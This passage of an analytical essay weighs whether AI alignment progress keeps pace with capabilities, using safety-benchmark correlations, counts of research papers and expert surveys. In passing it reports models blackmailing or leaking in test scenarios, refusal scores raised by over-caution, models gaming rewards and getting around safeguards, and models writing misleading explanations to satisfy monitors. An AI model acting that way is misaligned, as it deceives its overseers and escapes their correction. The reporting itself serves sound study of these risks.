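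A high correlation with capability also doesn't show how much a safety score rises as capability rises. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, nostalgebraist pointed out that a company can only advertise a safety score as a big advance if the score rises a lot with capability. A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can be 0.9 for a benchmark on which the best and worst models are 2 points apart. On such a benchmark, a safety method that added 10 points would stand out despite the high correlation. adamk largely agreed, and said the team had chosen correlation to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

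The correlation between safety scores and capability also depends on the kind of capability. In the conference version, which splits the component into parts, TruthfulQA has a correlation of 0.86 with knowledge but 0.61 with mathematics, and AdvGLUE has correlations of 0.71 and 0.37. When capability advances mainly in mathematics, as it has in some recent models, these safety scores may therefore rise less than an overall capability index would suggest.

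### Later tests on newer models

Most of the models that Ren and colleagues tested are far weaker than those of 2026, but one general factor still explains most of the variation in capability scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 common benchmarks.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the safety analysis. The researchers ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others meant to measure the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability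 was strongly negative. The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

The bias benchmark BBQ again appeared to test reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report with new commercial models.

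Refusal was the main exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company could raise its refusal score by making a model more cautious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off among 134 models. Its eight safety benchmarks measured three abilities rather than a single factor, and the strictness of a model's refusals was almost unrelated to the ability behind TruthfulQA. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors had one dominant factor, but their scenarios covered a different set of behaviors, and one AI judge scored all of them.

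Desai and colleagues found that whether an AI judge scored both benchmarks in a pair predicted their correlation much better than whether the two were meant to measure the same thing. Scores from automated audits could therefore agree partly because of how the AI judges work.

Tests of what models do as agents are closest to those audits, and their results seem only weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the least safe models compared. *PropensityBench* used LMArena to measure capability, but Ren and colleagues had counted it, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment.

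Wang and colleagues measured capability with two academic exams. They measured safety with jailbreaks and with fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail people or leak information. They started with 21 models from 2024 and 2025 and later added more.

| | First 21 models | Larger group (40 or 41 models) | Average within one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
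| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

In the first column, more capable models appear to have blackmailed more, but among the 19 models added later the correlation was 0.07. Neither change between the two groups was large enough to rule out chance. Correlations from small groups can be very misleading in this kind of study. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks with seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (0.02).

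The 2024 pattern generally holds for tests that a model can pass through knowledge or reasoning. For blackmail, jailbreaks and dangerous actions, a newer model's safety score is harder to predict from its capability, so these scores are better candidates for measuring the rate of alignment progress independently of capability. The evidence is thin, though, and most of it predates the strongest models of late 2026. The studies also cover a small part of the field, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

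### Newer models also get more safety training

A correlation across models does not show that capability caused the better safety scores. In the comments on the summary post, shash42 argued that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models usually get more safety training. The correlation might then reflect companies' past practices and reveal little about the benchmark. If companies started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, for example, WMDP's correlation with capability would turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

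adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on the choice of models and benchmarks. The team did not claim that they would persist in more capable models or after new safety methods. adamk saw them as a practical first step toward finding out which problems will remain as models grow, and thought the method worked best within one class of models, or even one family.

The team's own tables contain a partial answer to the objection. Base models have not had the later training that teaches assistants to behave, yet their correlations were still 0.70 for ETHICS, 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.91 for QuALITY, which safety training in newer models can hardly explain. Among the 26 chat models, eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and probably had similar safety training.

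The objection is stronger for harmful requests, where chat training greatly weakened the link between capability and misuse. With jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between safety and capability was −0.79 for base models, meaning that more capable models tended to be easier to misuse, and −0.31 for chat models.

Later studies also show that a correlation can come from differences unrelated to capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, better results on a version of MMLU went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Some models and some languages did better overall on both tests, and subtracting the averages for each model and each language reduced the correlation to −0.03. A model was therefore no harder to attack in languages where its ability was unusually good. Capability may still matter, because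 the subtraction also removes the differences in capability between models.

In the data from Wang and colleagues, the developer seemed to matter more than capability. Among models of similar capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. These estimates are rough because each developer had only a few models. They fit the idea that safety in these areas depends on what a company does, which a capability score doesn't capture.

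### When one advance raises both scores

Safety improvements that come from greater capability are still useful. If more capable models stop repeating falsehoods, their users benefit whether or not alignment researchers contributed. The conference version of the study calls a high correlation between capability and a meaningful safety measure "a good outcome". It recommends that researchers work on problems that greater capability will not solve, and that they look for training methods that make safety rise with capability, so that later models improve without further work. *The Sweet Lesson* similarly argues that safety methods should work better as developers use more computing power. One of its examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other and longer debates should give people more confidence in the result.

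Ren and colleagues also caution that a high correlation between a safety score and capability may not mean the safety problem will go away completely. Greater capability can also solve one problem while making another worse, such as misuse by someone who wants to build a weapon.

Often alignment work and capabilities work improve a score together, and then there may be no correct way to divide the credit. In the conference version, refusal to help with cyberattacks had a correlation of −0.25 with capability among base models and 0.55 among chat models. Making a model more capable tended to help only if the model had also had chat training. In an invented example with the same pattern, four models have these safety scores:

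| | Less capable | More capable |
|---|---|---|
| Without chat training | 40 | 30 |
| With chat training | 50 | 80 |

A company that adds both chat training and capability raises the score from 40 to 80. If it adds chat training first, the training raises the score by 10 points and the added capability raises it by another 30. If it adds capability first, the score drops by 10 points and the training then raises it by 50. The training's contribution to the 40-point gain is therefore either 10 or 50 points, depending on the order.

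Subtracting the effect of capability leaves it unclear how much progress to credit to alignment research when that research itself makes models more capable, as RLHF did. Suppose a new alignment method raises a model's capability score by 6 points and its safety score by 9, and models normally gain one safety point with each capability point. By the standard of differential progress, the method added 3 points of safety. But alignment researchers produced all 9, as well as the 6 capability points, which would normally count as progress in capabilities. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities over the past decade that the distinction between the two fields lost most of its meaning. This claim goes further than the benchmark evidence supports, because equally capable models still differ a good deal in resistance to jailbreaks and similar properties.

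## Counts of research papers

Researchers state in a paper what they worked on, so counting papers can separate safety work from capabilities work even where a model's test scores cannot. Paper counts also measure both fields in the same unit. If one field publishes 1,000 papers in a year and the other 11,000, rescaling cannot reverse their order. But these counts measure how much each field publishes, not how much progress it makes.

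Safety research is about 2 percent of AI research in one large count and 8.3 percent of the papers at leading conferences in another, and these figures seem inconsistent.

### A broad count of the whole literature

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks research using a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312 percent, but safety still made up about 2 percent of AI research.

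ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. This covers alignment with human values, but also robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. An article on making an image classifier handle blurry photographs can count. Most work on privacy does not count, nor does an article that only makes AI systems more accurate.

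To apply this definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords and similar clues, to label thousands more articles automatically, and trained a classifier on those labels. In a test, 73.1 percent of the articles the classifier labeled as safety were also safety according to the staff, and it found 79.8 percent of the articles the staff had marked as safety.

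If those rates held for the whole literature, the errors would nearly cancel. About 33,000 of the 45,000 articles would really be about safety, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 more, so the true total would be about 41,000. But ETO measured the rates on a collection gathered partly for its likely relevance to safety. Safety articles are rare in the whole literature, so even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. A share of 2 percent implies more than two million AI articles, and wrongly tagging 1 percent of them would add over 20,000.

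Some of the rules could also use an article's publication year. If they made recent articles more likely to count as safety, the method produced part of the measured growth. ETO's data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, which would instead make growth look slower.

ETO has since moved its data forward a year, to 2019–2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles in the new data, or 21 percent, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10 percent of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, of which safety would be close to 3 percent. These are rough inferences from rounded figures, and the apparent rise from 2 to 3 percent may not be real.

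The American figures are another reason for caution in comparing releases, because a change in the database can easily be mistaken for a change in research. An earlier release, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, attributed 40 percent of safety articles to American authors. The share was 30 percent, or about 13,500 articles, in the next release and is 21 percent in the latest. The number of American articles therefore fell, even though the latest release covers a later period and American output was growing. In October 2025, ETO changed how it matches authors to organizations, which probably explains much of the drop.

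### A narrow count at three conferences

A 2026 study covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general conferences in machine learning. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, meaning mainly misalignment and other risks from the most capable models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

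| Year | Safety papers | All others | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports a very similar trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these three. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Silva also used DeepSeek models, so the two studies may share some errors. But Silva repeated part of the work with a model from a different family, and the two models' decisions on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics matched 98 percent of the time.

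### Why the two counts differ

ETO's 2 percent and the conference study's 8.3 percent differ mostly because they cover different periods. ETO's figure is an average over six years ending in 2023, just before the steepest rise at the conferences. From 2019 to 2023, nearly the same years, 215 of the 22,661 papers accepted by the three conferences were safety papers. That is 0.9 percent, less than half of ETO's share.

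ETO's broader definition probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. ETO counts robustness, explainability and bias as safety, while the conference study put much of that work in other classes. ETO also includes journals and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from every field that uses AI. The conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so their totals depend partly on what reviewers like.

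The definition of safety research affects the measured growth as well as the number of papers. Silva counted ethics papers, which cover fairness, privacy and accountability, separately from safety papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282. The combined number of safety and ethics papers grew sevenfold, from 352 to 2,495, while the number of all accepted papers grew threefold. Ethics was already an established subject in 2020, so including it makes the starting count much larger. This helps explain why ETO, which counts bias and explainability, found slower growth than the conference study.

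Silva regards the narrow definition as a consequential choice because it leaves out harms that AI systems already do to particular groups. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's data mention race.

Both counts cover safety research, which is broader than alignment research. In the conference study, the categories closest to alignment as defined here are alignment training and scalable oversight (the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors). Together they make up 621 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 27 percent. The largest category is interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, with 657 papers. Some of that work contributes directly to alignment, but a paper explaining how a model does arithmetic may not.

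Some topics central to worries about future systems have very few papers. The conference study found 34 papers on scheming and deception and 9 on control, which means using a model safely even if it is misaligned. Silva found 14 and 2, respectively.

### Growth, share and the gap

From 2019 to 2026, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences increased 111-fold, while the number of all other papers increased fourfold. Safety is catching up very quickly by that measure, but the difference between the two yearly totals widened from 2,683 papers to 9,981, because the total for other papers rose by over 8,000 and the total for safety papers rose by 990.

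Papers per year are a rate, like miles per hour. If a cyclist speeds up from 1 mile per hour to 10 and a car from 30 to 60, the cyclist's speed has grown tenfold and the car's has only doubled, but the car pulls away faster than before. If every paper represented the same amount of progress, the rest of machine learning would have moved 299 times as fast as safety in 2019 and 11 times as fast in 2026. Safety's rate of progress would have grown by a larger factor but remained lower. Over all eight years, safety would have made 2,328 units of progress and the rest of machine learning 53,466.

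The right comparison depends on what safety papers have to accomplish. If every advance in capabilities creates a certain amount of new safety work, the ratio is the right measure, and it has improved from 299 other papers per safety paper to 11. If aligning powerful AI requires a fixed body of knowledge, the relevant measures are how quickly safety papers accumulate and how much remains to be learned. The number of papers in other fields would then matter mainly for how soon that knowledge is needed.

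The growth figure also depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the classifier had missed five more that year, the increase would be 71-fold instead of 111-fold, but the gap would barely change, since five papers are few compared with thousands. Starting from 2020 makes the increase 38-fold.

The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, so they don't show the growth in both groups. Silva counted 5,286 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. If NeurIPS accepted as many in 2026, with the same share on safety as the other two conferences, the three conferences would have about 1,440 safety papers that year and the gap would be about 14,400.

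"All others" is also a poor stand-in for capabilities research. It includes work on fairness, reliability and explainability, which many people would call safety. The "general capabilities" class may not be much better, because it covers everything outside the other three classes, including theory and applications that do little to make leading models more capable.

ETO also has data on large language model research, a field somewhat closer to capabilities. Researchers published more than 130,000 articles on these models between 2019 and 2024, and the field grew by 886 percent. Of the ten countries that published the most safety articles, only India increased its safety output faster, by 1,481 percent. China's safety output grew by 365 percent and the United States' by 66 percent. This makes safety look like the slower-growing field, the opposite of what the conference percentages suggest.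 But research on language models also started from a small base, and some of those articles are about safety.

### Publications by three AI companies

The conferences and ETO's database cover mostly work from outside the leading AI companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers what three of those companies publish. The data, collected in January, consist of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model classified each item by title alone as safety, capabilities or something else, and Finke fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

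Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke because Anthropic has a reputation as the safety-minded company, and Finke concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. However, the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke also warned that a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers are very different to count as one unit each.

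Commenters on Finke's post raised more serious problems. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work on a separate blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Google DeepMind publishes many natural science papers, which lower safety's share of the total but don't show how the company divides its work on language models. Finke agreed that the count should be redone to include Anthropic's other blog. Until someone does that, the decline at Anthropic is weak evidence about its research.

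*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger sample of papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides credit for each paper by the number of authors from each institution. Work on safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the output of five companies (these three, Meta and Microsoft) and 12 percent of the output of six American universities. Both shares are far above ETO's 2 percent, partly because the sample includes only generative AI and a few leading institutions.

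### Work that the counts miss

A commenter on Finke's post argued that what matters is the share of work on the most advanced language models that concerns safety, and that this share cannot be measured from published papers. Companies seldom publish methods that make their best models more capable, but many still publish their safety work. Suppose a company writes 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers a year, then starts keeping half of the capabilities papers secret. Safety papers would rise from 20 to 33 percent of its publications, even though its research had not changed.

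Strauss and colleagues found signs that publishing declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons, but also note that it has shifted from pure research toward products.

Counts also miss much safety work because it appears in workshops, company reports and forum posts. A count of conference papers therefore understates both fields, and nobody knows which one it understates more. ETO warns against using its paper counts alone to decide which countries or organizations are "ahead" or "behind", since published research is only one kind of activity, and the same caution applies to comparing fields.

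Relabeling affects the trend in paper counts more than their level. The classifiers use titles and abstracts, so their results depend on how researchers describe their work. A researcher who used to write about "robust text classification" can present much the same experiments as work on "safeguards for language models". Safety papers at the three conferences increased from 101 to 370 in a single year, 2024, and newly trained specialists are unlikely to account for all of the increase.

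In the conference study, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to one of the main AI companies or to an organization, program or funder dedicated to safety. By 2026, only 150 of 954 were. The growth therefore came mostly from researchers outside the established safety community. They may have taken up new problems or renamed old ones, and the count does not distinguish between the two.

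Silva's method does more to screen out papers that mention safety only in passing. The model first selected 3,172 papers as possible safety research, erring on the side of inclusion. It then assessed how central safety was to each paper, and 69 percent were kept. Agreement between Silva's two models, corrected for chance, was lowest on centrality.

A safety paper may have no bearing on the most serious risks. The conference study does not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this badly and people sometimes disagreed about it. A paper that solves a major problem therefore counts the same as one that slightly improves a benchmark score.

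### AI-written papers and the limit on submissions

AI tools have also made papers easier to produce. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and names AI tools as one cause of the increase. The Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over about two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Moderators complained of papers with little substance and of "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several papers.

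AI tools probably inflate the output of some fields more than others. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. Experiments that need only a model and an automatic score are presumably among the easiest to hand to an AI agent, so safety papers may have multiplied faster than some others for reasons that have little to do with progress. The same is true of much capabilities research. If AI tools inflated every field's output by the same factor, safety's share of papers would stay the same, but the gap between the numbers of safety and capabilities papers would widen.

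Peer review did little to stop the number of accepted papers from rising with submissions, because the conferences' acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 percent throughout the period.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count toward the limit and objects that the amount of science entering the record will now depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. A drop in preprint counts after that date could be due to the limit rather than a decline in research.

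Submissions had not dropped by November. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted.

### What citations add

Citations seem to offer a way to weight papers by importance. In ETO's data for 2018–2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. Weighting by citations raises safety's share of AI research from about 2 percent to about 3.5 percent. It can also reverse a ranking. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues studied, the universities produced more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but the companies' papers had about 50 percent more citations in total.

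A few papers can dominate citation totals. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omitted an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did include had 17,709 citations combined, so adding the missing one would raise the company's total by nearly three quarters. That paper used RLHF, which advanced both alignment and capabilities, so its citations don't measure progress in alignment alone.

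A paper can also attract citations because it provides a convenient test, because it is wrong in an interesting way, or because many people work on the same subject. A safety paper could be widely cited without making any model safer. AI-written papers may make citation counts less reliable too, since each one adds its own references.

The hardest problem in judging recent progress is that new papers have had little time to be cited. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) suggests that citations to AI papers published after 2020 may look low for this reason. This affects safety more than the rest of machine learning, because 75 percent of the safety papers in the conference study date from 2025 or 2026, compared with 42 percent of the others. Comparing papers only with others from the same year, as ETO does when it identifies highly cited work, removes much of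 this bias, but papers a few months old have hardly any citations to compare.

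## Surveys and judgments of experts

Citations take years to build up, but an expert can judge a new result as soon as it appears and can consider things that nobody publishes or tests. People who say that alignment lags behind capabilities often rely on such judgments. However, most of the experts were answering a broader question than how the two fields' progress compares, one that also involves how hard alignment is and how soon anyone will need it.

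### The "on track" survey of 2024

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, invited researchers to take an online survey. The invitation, *survey for alignment researchers*, promised a $40 donation to a safety organization for each alignment researcher who took part. About 125 people did, nearly all of whom had seen the invitation on the LessWrong forum.

One statement read "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio's web page *We do alignment work on neglected approaches* states that under 10 percent of alignment researchers expect current methods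 to solve alignment before AGI arrives. That figure presumably comes from the same survey, but the wording is different. Research can be on track even if current methods are inadequate, if researchers find better ones in time.

The respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports that respondents knew very well which kinds of research their colleagues favored, but misjudged some of their broader opinions. They wrongly thought most colleagues expected AGI within five years. They also thought their colleagues saw alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, but most did not. One researcher's impression of what the field believes is therefore weak evidence of its actual views.

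Respondents also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were. Most doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, but they were fairly optimistic, or at least not pessimistic, about it making significant progress before AGI. Asking researchers about solving alignment can therefore give a much gloomier impression than asking the same people about progress.

About 18 percent of respondents led or helped to lead an alignment organization, and about 80 percent had funding for their work. But most were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. One reader had abandoned the form because it was long and asked irrelevant questions, and suspected that busier, more senior researchers had done the same. AE Studio replied that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many other organizations had completed it. This shows that the sample was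 varied, though a single respondent was enough to put an organization on the list.

AE Studio also had a stake in the result. It works on neglected approaches to alignment, and Berg and colleagues, who are open about their preference for such approaches, cite the field's pessimism as a reason to pursue them. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because they came before the first reasoning models, the misbehavior of early 2025 and the better audit scores that followed.

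### Difficulty, speed and deadline in one answer

To judge whether alignment is on track, a researcher has to estimate how much work remains, how fast the field is getting through it, and when AGI will arrive. Her answer combines these estimates, so it can get worse even while alignment research speeds up.

Suppose that in 2024 a survey respondent thinks alignment needs eight more years of work at the current pace, and that AGI is ten years away. She agrees that the field is on track. By 2026, six years of work remain at the old pace. The field has just doubled its speed, so it will need only three years, but she now expects AGI in two. She therefore disagrees that the field is on track, even though alignment research has sped up.

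In 2022, Apart Research, a safety research group, tried to collect separate estimates of when AGI and a solution to alignment would arrive. At a meeting in London, fourteen people marked on a whiteboard when they expected AGI. They then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment, but very few had ever considered the question. The latest date they gave was 2037.

Apart Research modeled the date when alignment would be solved as a bell curve centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years. It compared random draws from this curve and from a public forecast of AGI's arrival, and calculated a 58.73 percent chance that alignment would be solved first. This figure is too precise for a calculation based on a few marks on a whiteboard. The same curve implies a chance of about 7 percent that somebody had solved alignment before 2022. A reader also objected that the calculation treated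 the two dates as independent, which is unlikely, since AI systems close to AGI could speed up alignment research. Apart Research answered that it had meant only to illustrate what people could calculate with better models.

The group also asked what would count as a solution, and suggested asking 15 recognized experts how confident they were that a proposed method would make very powerful AI good for humanity. This would have given forecasters a definite outcome to predict, but that outcome would have been the result of another expert survey.

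### What other surveys have asked

An older survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), compared alignment with the rest of AI on difficulty rather than progress. AI experts read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI, then compared the problem he describes with other problems in their field. About 33 percent thought it was harder, 42 percent as hard, and 26 percent easier. Few of them had probably studied it closely, since 63 percent considered it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems.

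Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 come close to asking about the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research. In *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers rated 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability (roughly, how easy it is to make progress). Tractability is related to speed, but the researchers did not rate capabilities research, so their ratings can't be used to compare the two fields.

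The survey report ranks the areas by multiplying their ratings for importance and tractability, and such a ranking can depend on how the answers are numbered. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, an area rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability scores 5, and an area rated 2 for both scores 4. If the same answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the first area scores 0 and the second scores 1, which reverses their order.

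In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on threats to humanity's future surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033. The organizers did not ask whether alignment was keeping pace with capabilities.

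The survey's questions about resources do not measure how progress in alignment compares with progress in capabilities, because someone can think that alignment is far behind and still expect extra money to do more good in politics. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents averaged −0.14 on whether to direct more resources to the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15 percent named technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources. The respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misaligned AI. In memos written for the summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going.

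The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The highlights of its fourth wave, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, cover coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centers. None of them concerns alignment. A set of forum polls from 2026, *community polls on alignment controversies ii*, covered whether research was on track, but only for research on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale.

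### Individual verdicts

There is no survey on the question, so the best evidence of expert opinion in 2026 comes from individuals who explained their views. Some had become much less worried. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough.

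Garriga-Alonso gives two main reasons. The first is that models learn a good understanding of human values from the text they train on. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were unsure this was possible. The second is that developers can make many mistakes and learn from them. New models are expensive and progress has been smooth, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage.

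David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, previously estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40 to 50 percent. In January 2026 he lowered it to 5 to 8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and was hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

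Both researchers had come to believe that less alignment work remained than they had thought. If they are right, the field might finish in time even if it moves slowly. Neither judgment implies that alignment research is moving quickly, and Dalrymple's estimate assumes that it stops.

Hubinger disagrees about how much work remains. Writing as evhub in November 2025, he revisited three ways training might produce a misaligned model. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

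- **Predicting text.** He had given a 5 to 10 percent chance that this stage of training alone would create a misaligned model. Larger models had shown little sign of it, so he lowered the estimate to between 1 and 5 percent.
- **Misaligned characters.** He had given a 10 to 15 percent chance to the danger that reinforcement learning would bring out bad characters the model had picked up from its training text. This had happened, but so far the characters had been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad intentions.
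- **Long tasks in the real world.** He had given a 20 to 25 percent chance to the danger that training a model to, say, run a business for profit would reward it for gaining resources and power. Companies had done little training of this kind, so there was hardly any evidence either way.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso both think that current models mostly behave well, but they disagree about whether developers will be able to detect future failures. Garriga-Alonso's argument requires that they can, because developers can't learn from mistakes they don't notice. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better, and says that the field has not yet faced the problem of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. Barak is closer to Garriga-Alonso on this point, as he sees only a limited gap between observed and actual alignment.

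Other experts' judgments also include political forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that the basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and large investments in safety. Russell said in December 2025 that aligned AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and would not do so without regulation. Either could become more pessimistic because of an election result, even if the research had not changed.

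*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that by November 2026, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others wanted companies to stop training new models.

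The sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning makes models both more capable and better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

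These accounts deserve weight because they concern models that outsiders cannot test, while the audit scores that encouraged Leike in January came from much weaker models. But the sources are anonymous, and a reporter can find two dozen worried people in companies with thousands of employees even if most of their colleagues are calm. "Many employees" could mean a small minority or nearly everyone.

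The sources also described a widening gap between what models can do and how well people can control them. This comparison has the usual problem that nobody has measured both on one scale. The claim needs no common unit, however, if the sources meant that methods that used to control models are now failing, because that describes a decline in one thing. In a September post on X that Mills quotes, Hubinger made a more direct claim about rates, writing that development was quickly becoming too fast for "us" to keep safe.

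### Who gets asked

Garriga-Alonso's departure shows how survey results from alignment researchers can become more pessimistic without anyone changing their mind. People who decide alignment is nearly solved have less reason to stay in the field, and once they leave, surveys of the field no longer include them. People who think alignment is hopeless may leave too. Capabilities researchers are selected differently, since someone who believed the work would probably end in disaster might not do it.

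The choice of respondents was a similar problem in the February survey. One critic guessed that the people invited to the summit represented about 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety and related risks. An organizer agreed that the invitations reflected the event's focus, but said the answers varied widely. Other readers pointed out that people who think AGI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety. Half of the respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for a 50 percent chance of AGI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of the answers for full automation of human work ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ, and AI improved a lot between the surveys, but the choice of respondents probably explains much of the difference.

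Interviews let people explain their answers, but they are still subject to selection bias. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study based on 17 interviews, included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and very pessimistic organization, because none of the staff the interviewer approached were available. Several participants criticized the institute. Participants also understood the questions somewhat differently, so some apparent disagreements may have come from those different interpretations.

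### Forecasts with an outcome

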